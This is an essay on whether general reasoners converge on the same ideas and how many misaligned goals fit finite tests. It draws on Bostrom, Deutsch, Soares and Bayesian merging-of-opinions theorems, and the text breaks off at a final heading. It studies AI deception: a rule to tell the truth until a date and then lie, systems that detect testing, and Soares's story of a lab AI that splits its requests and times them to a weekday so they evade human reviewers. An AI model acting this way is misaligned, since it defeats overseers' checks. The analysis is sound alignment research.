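# Whether general reasoners converge on the same ideas, and how many misaligned goals they could hold

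## What the question asks

A general reasoner is a system that can learn and reason in any domain, including domains its makers never prepared it for. Humans are the usual example. Several companies are trying to build artificial ones, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much they would have in common. The disagreement matters most for AI alignment, which *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes as the attempt to get artificial systems to pursue the objectives people have in mind. People can predict a good deal about a system before it is built if general reasoners end up thinking alike. But if their goals can vary without limit, testing may never establish which goals a given system has.

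One view is that a mind general enough to think anything will find every useful idea by some route. Thane Ruthenis argues forcefully for this view in the LessWrong essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He says humans can model any mathematical object, and when working memory runs out they can group details together or use pen and paper, so their limits are only quantitative. He also argues that engineers would gain little by deleting a general system's machinery for deception, because the system could build new machinery that did the same job "in a round-about way".

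The other view is that however a system is tested, an infinite number of misaligned goals will fit the results. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues this in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until a certain date and then lie. Every test before that date fits both rules. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy example. One system outputs 1 for every number above 0.04, another for every number above 0.06, and only the first counts as aligned. A tester who never tries a number between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot tell the systems apart.

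These views could both be true, even though minds turn out alike under one and vary endlessly under the other. Explaining why requires defining some terms and separating claims that people often confuse.

### The terms

An idea here is anything a reasoner can think and use: a concept, a belief, a plan or a method. A reasoner's reach is the set of ideas it could form given enough time and memory, and a route is a chain of thought that leads it to one of them. Convergence means that different reasoners arrive at the same ideas. This is vague until we specify the kind of idea, because two chess players can share the concept of a sound sacrifice and disagree about whether a particular sacrifice is sound.

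A general reasoner can reason about anything, but not necessarily well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets a higher standard for artificial general intelligence, which must apply skills such as reasoning, memory and planning at or above human level across a wide range of real-world tasks. A slow and forgetful system could be a general reasoner and still fall far short of that standard.

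A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, says that Bostrom never seems to define final goals in the book. It defines them as an agent's reason for being, and says the agent tailors everything else it does to achieving them. A misaligned goal is a final goal whose pursuit conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend. Ngo and colleagues use a broader standard, widespread human preferences about how AI should behave. The two definitions give different results when a developer intends something that most people would object to.

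A neural network's final goal, if it has one, comes from training, not from a programmer. The network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right one (the loss), and run an algorithm called gradient descent that adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text this way. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it produces answers or actions and receives a score for each (the reward), and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Both stages select for behaviour, so if the finished network contains something that works as a goal, it is there because it helped produce behaviour that scored well, and more than one goal may do that. Ngo and colleagues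 describe a toy agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them had no box to open.

The agent's training had not determined its goal. This is a case of underdetermination, in which a finite body of evidence fits more than one rule. Which rule a learning method arrives at depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its data rather than others. To guess the result, an outsider needs a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

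### Five claims

The two opening views draw on five separate claims.

1. A general reasoner can think any idea.
2. It has many routes to each idea.
3. Different general reasoners arrive at the same ideas.
4. They arrive at the same final goals.
5. The possible range of misaligned goals is unlimited.

Two imaginary chess engines illustrate the difference. Both store the same openings, and for any position, both compute the same evaluation, a number that estimates who would win with good play from there. The programs could differ by only a minus sign, which makes one engine, Win, choose the move that leads to the highest evaluation for its own side and the other, Lose, choose the move that leads to the lowest.

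The shared knowledge has some basis in real engines. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, picked up a range of human chess concepts. Ngo and colleagues note that programmers had written some of these, such as king safety, by hand into the evaluation function of Stockfish, another leading engine. But chess programs are specialists, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats programs like Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI. Win and Lose can therefore show which claims follow from which, but they are not evidence of how general reasoners turn out.

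Claim 1 does not entail claim 3. A reasoner that can think any idea can also think false ones. It can consider both "this sacrifice wins" and "this sacrifice loses", and that ability does not determine which it will believe, or whether it will ever look at the position. Two engines able to examine every legal line could still examine different ones in any finite time. Adding claim 2 is not enough, since a reasoner with many routes to the truth may also have many routes to error. Deriving claim 3 requires further premises, for instance that the reasoners meet similar evidence and benefit from being accurate. Claim 3 does not entail claim 1 either, since Win and Lose agree about everything they can think about but can think only about chess.

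Ruthenis's essay has this gap, and he fills it with a second argument. His first argument, which supports claim 1, is an analogy to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computing system model any other computable system. His second is an analogy to probability theory, which he regards as the correct way to draw inferences from a limited point of view, so that anything that reasons correctly would implement it. The second analogy is an argument for convergence on a method, and a reader who accepts the first can still reject it.

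The step from claim 3 to claim 4 fails because Win and Lose share concepts, beliefs and methods of evaluation but play for opposite results. Each could work out the other's best move. More knowledge would not make their goals converge. If a programmer made the shared evaluation more accurate, Win would win more often and Lose would lose faster. Ngo and colleagues describe the same effect in systems that use one learned component to predict outcomes and another to score them. If the scoring component is biased, better predictions can worsen the results because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

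In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes" because, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for some weak constraints: a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He compares the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Someone who rejects Hume may answer that chess evaluations are the wrong sort of belief, and that a mind which grasped a moral truth would thereby want to act on it. That may be so, but it is an extra premise about moral knowledge that claim 3 does not contain. Ruthenis emphasizes what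 general minds share, but he also writes that general intelligence can serve arbitrary objectives.

Claim 4 is only about final goals. Agents with different final goals may still share instrumental goals, because some means are useful for many ends. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and claims it for a wide range of final goals but not all of them. His examples include self-preservation and keeping one's present goals intact. A faster processor would help both chess engines, but time on the clock is useful only to Win, since Lose can lose by letting it run out.

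Claim 5 is compatible with claims 1 to 3. Chess engines with the same knowledge of the game could have any of endlessly many goals, such as playing for a draw, promoting as many pawns as possible, marching the king into the far corner, or winning the first thousand games and losing every game after that. If anything, claim 1 supports claim 5, because a mind that can represent any outcome has more outcomes it could aim at. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, as theoretical constructions and as physically possible agents. Claim 5 requires only that such agents can exist. It is also compatible with claim 4, unless claim 4 means that general reasoners must share their final goals. Countless goals could be possible even if nearly every reasoner that anyone actually builds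 ends up with the same few.

### Possible range and likely range

The possible range of a system's goals includes every goal it could have, however unlikely. The likely range includes only the goals that carry most of the probability, given how the system was made. The likely range can be very narrow even if the possible range is unlimited.

Suppose a workshop makes chess engines that always play to win, except for one in a thousand that switches to playing to lose after some number of games. Half of these faulty engines switch after one game, a quarter after two, an eighth after three, and so on. A buyer tests an engine for ten games, and it plays to win in all of them. Infinitely many faulty designs fit that record, because the switch could come after ten games or any larger number, but their combined probability is only about two in a million. Now suppose the engine comes from a crook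 who rigs nine in ten of his engines to start playing to lose after a thousand games, while the rest always play to win. If the buyer gets the same results from the same ten-game test, the chance that her engine is rigged is still nine in ten.

The first buyer has almost nothing to fear despite the endless list of faulty designs left, while the second has only one design to worry about and should return the engine. Treating all the alternatives as equally likely does not rescue an argument based on their number, because the probabilities on an endless list can't all be equal. They must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to more than 1 otherwise.

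A forum reply, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, makes a similar point about computer chips. If unlimited alternatives ruled out reliability, nobody could ensure that even a division circuit works correctly. Yet in the thirty years after its 1994 recall, Intel avoided another major recall over a mistake in a processor's digital design. The comparison is logically fair, but it offers less reassurance about AI, because Intel's engineers designed their circuits and can reason about every part of them, whereas nobody designed the circuits inside a trained network. Agarwal illustrates the relevant distinction with sorting algorithms. People accept one because a proof covers every possible list, which a long record of correctly sorted lists cannot do.

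For a network, the training process takes the place of the workshop, and much depends on that process's inductive bias. A bias towards simple rules would count against an engine that switches after a thousand games, because such an engine needs a counter. It would not count against Lose, which is exactly as simple as Win, so evidence has to exclude Lose, which would take only a game or two. The hard cases are simple goals that fit everything in training but are not the intended ones, as with the agent that collected keys. Ngo and colleagues stress that the training algorithm, not the model, does the selecting, and that it selects for low loss and properties such as simplicity, not specifically for goals people would like.

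On this picture, tests are still useful but not sufficient. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers systems that can detect signs of being tested. He proves, under stated assumptions, that good behaviour in a finite set of tests places such a system in a class of policies that all comply under test conditions, but does not identify which policy it has. He adds that testing is still informative. Assigning probabilities to the policies in that class requires a view of which ones training tends to produce. Bostrom denied that his thesis makes prediction hopeless and named three grounds for prediction: the designers may have succeeded in building in the goal they wanted, a mind copied from a human brain may inherit human motives, and many different final goals give an agent the same instrumental reasons.

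Much of the disagreement among researchers is about the likely range. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour whatever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and they give reasons why these might include misaligned goals, such as that human supervisors regularly reward a convincing answer over a true one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that goals may misgeneralise to some degree in new environments, but denies that any known example comes close to the degree a catastrophe would require. It notes that many of the examples rely on very simple systems, and adds that any current language model could explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. This last point is weaker than the others, because Lose could explain just as well why its moves are bad, and whether understanding the intended goal makes a model more likely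 to adopt it depends on how training works.

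## Can a general reasoner reach any idea, and by how many routes?

The best-known argument that a general reasoner can reach any idea comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing. It starts from universal, or Turing-complete, computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run. Alan Turing described the first such machine in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules, and given a description of another machine, it can simulate that machine step by step.

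Even a very simple system can be universal. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, though far more slowly.

### From computers to minds

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this fact to minds. His argument has four premises.

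1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. Technology can give people whatever extra speed and memory they need.

If all four are true, humans can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can. Deutsch uses this conclusion to argue against the fear that such systems will be as far above people as people are above insects.

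The LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes and debates a similar argument from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers and paper can make up the difference. If they lack something no tool could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. The second half of this reply is weak. Chimpanzees can't follow quantum theory, yet it isn't supernatural, and there could be ordinary explanations that humans can't follow either. Deutsch needs to show that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not.

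The premise that thinking is computation has some support from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require physical objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so a computer could emulate one. People who think minds are not physical will reject this.

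A person can carry out a computation without understanding the ideas involved. Suppose a woman with a pencil and unlimited paper works through every computation in an alien's brain while the alien thinks about its favourite theory. She need not understand the theory herself. One commenter in the LessWrong thread says that in cases like this the understanding must lie in the combined system of person and pencil, not in the person's brain. Another uses the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. This commenter says they could probably compute A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but would be no closer to understanding the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world.

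Deutsch knows that these are different abilities. A universal computer runs programs it is given, whereas what he calls a universal explainer has to create its own explanations. He writes that there may be levels of universality in between, but he "tentatively" assumes that the relevant attributes can't be achieved separately, because they seem to have arrived together in humans. Mathematicians have proved that universal computers exist, but the universal explainer is a conjecture based on humans alone.

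Ruthenis relies more on people's ability to group details together. They can treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. Markets follow different rules from traders, but people can learn those rules too. If mathematics can describe everything that exists, and people can model any mathematical object, then they can comprehend any system.

He also argues that any generally capable agent must have this ability, because the world is too big to fit inside an agent's mind. The agent has to work with summaries, and it can't know in advance what kind of summary the next problem will require. This argument applies only to agents that must keep solving new kinds of problem, as scientists do. Bacteria also live in a world far larger than themselves, but a few fixed responses are enough for them to cope.

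Ruthenis treats generality as all or nothing because universality is all or nothing. An early commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* pointed out that the threshold for universality is extremely low, since even Rule 110 passes it. If minds are similar, some neural networks of the 1990s may already have crossed the threshold, and crossing it is little evidence of what a system can do in practice. The reply under the essay conceded that the threshold is low, but added that a general intelligence needs more than a universal component, because the component has to operate on the system's own concepts and the system has to use it to think. This is plausible, but like Deutsch's concession, it weakens the analogy with computers, because the argument now depends on a conjecture about how minds work and not only on the theorem about computers.

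The two men don't even agree on what that conjecture should be. Ruthenis models correct reasoning on probability theory. Deutsch thinks updating probabilities is inadequate because it can only adjust or choose among guesses a thinker already has, and the hard part is coming up with new ones.

### Finite memory and finite time

Strictly speaking, no brain or physical computer is universal, because universality requires unlimited memory. A defender of Deutsch in the thread answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. But understanding an idea seems to involve holding many parts of it in mind at once, and external storage doesn't help much with that. Another commenter says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but the child would not have understood why he was doing it and could not have worked out the rules again if he forgot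 them.

The same commenter accepts that his future self might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain until his thoughts ran through it seamlessly. If so, Deutsch and Ruthenis are right that the limit is quantitative, but removing it would require changing the thinker, which pen and paper don't do.

Brains may also have limits that extra memory would not remove. A universal computer can load any program, but nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so innate features of language or perception might permanently constrain human thought. This is difficult to test because nobody can give an example of an idea that humans cannot form, and at most a person could notice being confused.

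Time is a more practical problem. Suppose an idea consists of 20 choices with ten options each, and wrong combinations give no hints about the right one. A reasoner that tries a million combinations per second would need about three million years to try all 10^20, while one a million times faster would need about three years. Both could reach the idea given enough time, but the slower one will almost certainly never have it. Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought as much as machine thought, which would close the gap, but this is a forecast about engineering that universality doesn't guarantee.

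The ideas that real reasoners reach depend heavily on what guides their search. Deutsch himself believes, for example, that prehistoric people had the mental potential of modern humans through a very long period in which almost nothing changed. He thinks their cultures suppressed novelty so thoroughly that children grew up psychologically unable to deviate from tradition. This history is speculative, but if he is right, people capable of the same ideas as Einstein never got beyond the ideas they inherited.

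### Is generality one capacity?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and calls it more general the more goals and environments it covers. By this definition generality is a matter of degree, and no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment. Humans, for example, can't sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. There is also no single scale for measuring general intelligence. A formula could combine all of a system's abilities into one score, but a different and equally reasonable formula would give a very different result.

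Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial intelligence to be "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some tasks, worse than humans at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. They therefore warn against drawing conclusions from single tests, such as inferring that a system has broad abilities from a high IQ test score or that it lacks them from a bizarre error.

Some of this is compatible with Deutsch's view. People can't detect electrical fields or survive in the deep sea unaided, but they have built instruments and submarines that let them do both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are interested in what a system can achieve in a given environment, while Deutsch is interested in what it could ever come to understand. A system that could come to understand anything could still be strange, because that ability doesn't determine which ideas come to it easily.

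The main disagreement is whether there is a sharp break between narrow and general minds. One piece of evidence for a break, from the discussion under Ruthenis's essay, is that humans seem able to understand how any animal thinks. If there were no break, octopuses might often do things that worked for reasons people could never figure out. But octopuses may be too easy a test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that octopuses' goals are hard for people to understand, but note that octopuses are still animals that need to move around, find food and mate.

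Neural networks are a harder test. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the networks had not really learned the categories. One would expect strange intelligence to use patterns that people had not noticed. But researchers did work out what was happening, which is consistent with human reach being very wide.

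Working out afterwards how a system reached a dangerous idea may not be enough for someone who wants to keep the system away from it. They will naturally guard the routes that would occur to a person, but a system that thinks differently from people may have others.

### Many routes to one idea

Most developers would like a system that can do science but can't deceive them. Ruthenis compares this to wanting an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. To invent a new field of mathematics, a system must form unfamiliar concepts and reason with them. He thinks a system that can do that can also invent deception.

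Deutsch argues that nobody can prove, from the initial state of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), what it will never think. This resembles Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop. But under Turing's result people can still prove a great deal about particular programs, so Deutsch's claim is stronger. It is also true partly by definition. He holds that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, so he would not count a program as an AGI if people could know in advance which ideas it would never consider.

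Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more detailed argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), where he criticizes the plan of training an AI against deception until it stops deceiving. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Deceiving its operators would help the system achieve its aims. This is a fact about the world, and it stays true whatever the system is currently thinking.
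2. A generally intelligent system is good at finding and using facts that help it achieve its aims.
3. It finds them with general habits of thought, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Training strengthens these habits because they are useful for all sorts of harmless tasks.
4. The habits can combine in a way that takes advantage of the fact about deception, even though none of them is deceptive by itself.
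5. Training against recognizably deceptive thoughts leaves such combinations available, and training against new combinations in general would cripple the system.

Soares illustrates this with a story he calls fanciful and unlikely. An AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory has been trained in a way that gave it an internal mechanism for shutting down deceptive thoughts. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because human operators review the instructions, but whenever the AI starts to think about the cause, the mechanism shuts the thought down, and the AI treats the interruption as a technical fault. It then translates the situation into an abstract network and searches for a solution there, as it has done successfully with other problems. The search produces a plan to send a dozen or so smaller requests first and wait for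 a particular weekday. This plan would get the AI past the reviewers, but the mechanism doesn't trigger because it has never had to deal with networks.

The developers could try to extend the mechanism to cover abstract networks, but Soares says this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data. A system can do its work without plainly deceptive thoughts, but not without new combinations of ideas. If Deutsch is right, prehistoric societies closed off such combinations, which prevented heresy very effectively but also prevented nearly all invention.

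If Soares is right, success with early systems is weak evidence about later ones. A system with few general habits may be easy to make honest because it has few ways to discover that deception is useful. The habits can then develop gradually on problems that have nothing to do with deception. Developers watching for a gradual increase in deception might see none until the system applies a fully developed habit to a case where deceiving someone would help. In the most extreme version, the AI decides that a task is too hard and writes another AI to do it, but forgets to copy over the mechanism that stops deceptive thoughts. The mechanism doesn't prevent this because forgetting is not a deceptive thought.

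Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI's nearest remaining route would be as exotic as a network search and not "something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question. The answer matters for the argument because developers are much more likely to discover mundane routes during testing. Xu also thought that most people who hope to make AI honest would train it to report its internal workings faithfully, and would not rely on penalizing deception. Soares replied that this has a similar problem, because the AI may understand its own workings perfectly well but not care about reporting them, and making it care is difficult.

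### How much the number of routes matters

A toy calculation shows why many routes could be a problem. Suppose a system has k routes to an idea, and training closes each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that at least one route stays open is then 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one route, 64% for 20 routes and 99.4% for 100 routes. To keep that chance down to 5% with 100 routes, training would have to miss each route no more than about one time in 1,950.

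These numbers are made up. Nobody knows how to count a system's routes to an idea, or how reliably training closes them. A system may also miss a route that is still open, because it has limited time to search.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the routes are independent. If a single change closes all of them at once with probability 0.95, the chance that any route stays open is 5%, whether there are 20 routes or a million. In an intermediate case, a shared change works nine times in ten, and when it fails, training has to close 100 routes separately, each with the same 95% reliability. The chance that some route stays open is then 0.1 × 0.994, or about 10%.

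In the laboratory story, the operators could make such a change themselves. If they checked every request equally carefully, regardless of its length or the day, the AI would gain nothing by splitting up the instructions, however it approached the problem.

Soares offers two solutions, and the first does the same thing on a larger scale. Developers could build an AI that would not in fact further its aims by deceiving its operators. It could think as hard as it liked about whether to deceive them and still be harmless, because the correct answer would be no.

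Soares's other solution is to keep the AI from ever combining its habits of thought in a way that reveals that deception is useful. He suspects people have this in mind when they predict that honesty will be easy to train. He doesn't think it is impossible, but developers would need to know which habits the AI has and how it is recombining them, which he thinks requires much more understanding of its mind than people expect. Deception would still be useful, so developers would have to worry about every route that might lead the AI to it.

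Giving the AI a goal of not deceiving people is one way to make deception stop serving its aims. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a follow-up to Soares's post, explains why this differs from blocking thoughts. If a system's goals include not deceiving anyone, it has a reason to reject a deceptive plan however it arrived at it. Whether it does so then depends on its ability to recognize that the plan would deceive someone. The system can still know a great deal about deception, as a good fraud investigator does.

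Training would still have to produce that goal. Some readers of Soares's post thought it might, and compared deception to touching a hot stove. Someone who has burned her hand dislikes the thought of touching the stove again, and may also come to dislike the thought of wanting to, because wanting to makes her more likely to do it. Training might likewise make an AI averse to wanting to deceive. The AI would then use its intelligence to avoid deception, when it might otherwise have used it to get around a rule.

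Other readers pointed out that a deception is much harder to recognize than a hot stove. Developers can penalize only the deceptions they catch, so the AI might learn to avoid getting caught. It might also treat its aversion as an obstacle to its main goal, much as the AI in the story treated its interrupted thoughts as a fault. The defenders replied that the main goal need not win such a conflict. Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between engineering, A, and honesty, B, and values the result at log A + log B. It does best by splitting its effort equally. This proves that an agent can keep two competing goals, but not that training on rewards and penalties would produce such an agent.

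### Whether general reasoners choose their own goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the system's aims are fixed, but Dolgikh (2025) argues in *The Pursuit of General Intelligence and the Limits of Robust Alignment* that general intelligence may change them. According to a summary of the paper, *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* (Springer Nature Research Communities), the closer AI systems come to general intelligence, the more their ability to explore, adapt and develop goals may lead them away from human norms, and this divergence is "a logical consequence" of the properties that enable open-ended intelligence, not a design flaw.

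*The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) concludes that, under some reasonable assumptions, a system capable of reaching general intelligence will eventually be able to form its own views, intents and objectives. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (2024) holds that nothing guarantees an emerging intelligence would develop along human lines, including in its values and ethics.

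To conclude that a general reasoner's goals might drift, Dolgikh's argument adds the premise that general reasoners can revise their final goals as well as their beliefs and plans. The argument needs this premise because a reasoner that can think any idea can consider any goal, but can't necessarily adopt it. If the chess engine Win became a general reasoner but kept its rule for choosing moves, it could understand perfectly what it would be like to play to lose, and it would still play to win.

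Deutsch accepts this premise. He writes that objectives are ideas like any others, and that a thinker creates and improves them as it goes along. He later made the point more strongly in response to a test for general intelligence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed. Human thinking, he says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, is "primarily about choosing motivations". Ruthenis instead thinks that every step of general reasoning needs some objective, though any objective will do. His view leaves open whether a system would ever change its goals by thinking about them, although he expects systems to reflect on their desires and reach unpredictable conclusions.

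People who agree that a general reasoner can choose its goals can still disagree about what follows. Deutsch expects some artificial general intelligences to be criminals, just as some humans are, but he sees no reason why those raised in a decent society, with full rights, should generally become its enemies. Dolgikh's summary recommends monitoring systems for early signs of misalignment and planning for long-term coexistence with them. Neither position follows from the ability to choose goals. If a system can revise its goals, a good result in today's tests is weaker evidence about how it will behave next year, but a system that starts out misaligned could also change for the better. The preprint concludes that runaway general intelligence "cannot be excluded" but gives no probability.

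These arguments still support the claim that an idea is hard to exclude from a general reasoner if it is both true and useful to the system. A true idea leaves evidence, such as the delays at the laboratory, which might lead the AI back to the reviewers however its developers had trained it. If the idea is also useful, the AI has a reason to keep looking after one route is closed. But usefulness depends on the system's goals, and we can't infer those goals from the number of routes. Many different final goals could make it worthwhile to get past the reviewers, which is a case of instrumental convergence. AIs with different goals might also discover the same fact, such as that nobody checks short requests carefully, and use it differently. An AI that wanted its experiments to start quickly might send more short requests, while one that wanted its experiments to be safe might tell the reviewers.

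## Do independent reasoners arrive at the same beliefs?

Reasoners that can reach the same ideas may still believe different things, so showing that they will agree takes a separate argument. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, made a classic argument that investigators will eventually agree.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce thinks that in all scientific research, investigators can start from opposite views and the evidence will still force them to the same conclusion, whatever they would have liked to believe. His example is the speed of light. Different researchers can calculate it from transits of Venus and the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves, from eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or by the methods that the physicists Fizeau and Foucault used on Earth. Their first results may differ, but they move towards a single value as each researcher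 improves his method. Peirce defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

Peirce uses "fated" to mean only that the agreement is sure to come. He accepts that human stubbornness could delay it indefinitely, and that everyone might believe some arbitrary claim for as long as humanity lasts. But if humans died out and another species took up investigation, he thinks that species would eventually reach the true opinion. His claim therefore applies to any mind able and inclined to investigate.

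Part of this is true by definition. If truth is whatever investigators would finally agree on, then people who still disagree haven't investigated for long enough, and no observation could count against the theory. The measurements of light are real evidence, but they concern a question with a numerical answer that researchers can investigate in many ways. Peirce considers harder cases, such as the lost books of the ancients, and replies that nobody can be sure a question is unanswerable, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what stars are made of. This reply works for stars because their light still reaches us, but if a book burned and left no trace, two scholars could disagree about its contents forever because no evidence would remain to settle the question.

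Peirce calls the expectation of agreement a "great hope". *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018) reports that he later also described truth as what people would believe if they could find the right method of inquiry. This is a weaker prediction, because investigators who never find the right method may never agree.

### When forecasts merge

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that makes part of Peirce's hope precise. It concerns Bayesians, who give every hypothesis a prior probability and revise it by a fixed rule. When they get new evidence, they multiply the odds of one hypothesis against its rival by how many times as probable the evidence is under the first as under the second.

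Suppose two Bayesians watch the same endless series of observations. One assigns probabilities P to the possible events in the series, and the other assigns probabilities Q. The theorem requires every event with a probability above zero under Q to have one above zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity. If it holds, then with probability 1 according to Q, the two forecasts merge, meaning that the largest difference between P and Q over any future event, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, adds that if the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers give probability 1 to merging.

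Suppose Anna and Ben know that a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. Anna thinks the probability that it is biased is 0.9, and Ben thinks it is 0.1. They then see 16 heads in 20 tosses. That sequence is about 47 times more likely if the coin is biased (0.8^16 × 0.2^4) than if it is fair (0.5^20). Multiplying each person's prior odds by 47 raises Anna's probability of bias to about 0.998 and Ben's to about 0.84. After 32 heads in 40 tosses, both are above 0.99. Their forecasts of heads on the next toss started at 77% and 53%, and now both round to 80%.

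Clara gave the biased hypothesis a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so she will expect heads half the time after 40 tosses or 40 million. The condition fails because Anna and Ben think the share of heads might settle at 80%, and Clara's probabilities rule that out. It holds in the other direction, since Anna and Ben allow that the coin may be fair. Clara can therefore be certain, by the theorem, that the others will come to share her view.

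Clara thinks every finite run of heads and tails is possible, including 40 heads in a row. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, emphasize that someone with probabilities like hers seems open-minded about any finite number of tosses but is highly opinionated about infinite sequences. The theorem requires people to agree about what is possible in the long run, and they can disagree about that even if they all think every finite run is possible.

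Their proof of the theorem uses bets. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. They agree that the second will pay the first $11 for every tails and collect $9 for every heads. Both expect to win an average of $1 per toss. Over an endless series, each is certain of coming out ahead on average and thinks it impossible that the other will. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets whenever two Bayesians keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount. If the disagreement lasts, then, one of them considers a result possible that the other rules out, which violates the condition.

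In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a related result for two forecasters who keep issuing probabilities for the whole future. Either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. Roughly, a forecaster is discredited if a gambler could turn a small stake into unlimited wealth by betting at her odds. This gives some reason to expect forecasters who have long been accurate to agree, although a forecaster can do well for a long time before being discredited.

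Miller and Sanchirico doubt that the original theorem is as useful as it looks. They picture all possible histories as a tree that branches at every observation, with each observer assigning a probability to every branch. If two observers chose their probabilities at random, there would be no reason for those far out in the tree to be more alike than those near the trunk. The theorem's condition is easy to satisfy when both observers start with the same list of hypotheses and give each one some probability, as Anna and Ben did, but then most of their agreement was there before they saw any evidence.

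A shared list of hypotheses can also lead people to agree on something false. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a possibility neither Anna nor Ben had considered. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Anna would give the biased hypothesis a probability of only about 0.002, and Ben would give it even less, so both would wrongly predict heads half the time.

Merging also falls short of full agreement because the theorem concerns forecasts of what the observers will see, and people who agree on those may still disagree about the explanation. The economics paper *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* shows that people who are unsure how to interpret their evidence can end up with different beliefs even after infinitely many observations, and can be certain in advance that this will happen.

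Suppose a laboratory compares two medicines, A and B, one of which is better. In 80% of trials, the patients given the bottle marked A do better. Either A is the better medicine, or B is better and someone swapped the labels. Before the trials, Anna and Ben both gave A a 50% chance of being better, but Anna gave the labels a 90% chance of being right, while Ben gave them only 10%. Anna now thinks A is 90% likely to be better, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Both explanations predict the same trial results, so Anna and Ben agree on every forecast, and more trials won't settle their disagreement about the medicine. This is a simple example of underdetermination. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as a chemical analysis of the bottles.

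### Why different minds might consider the same hypotheses

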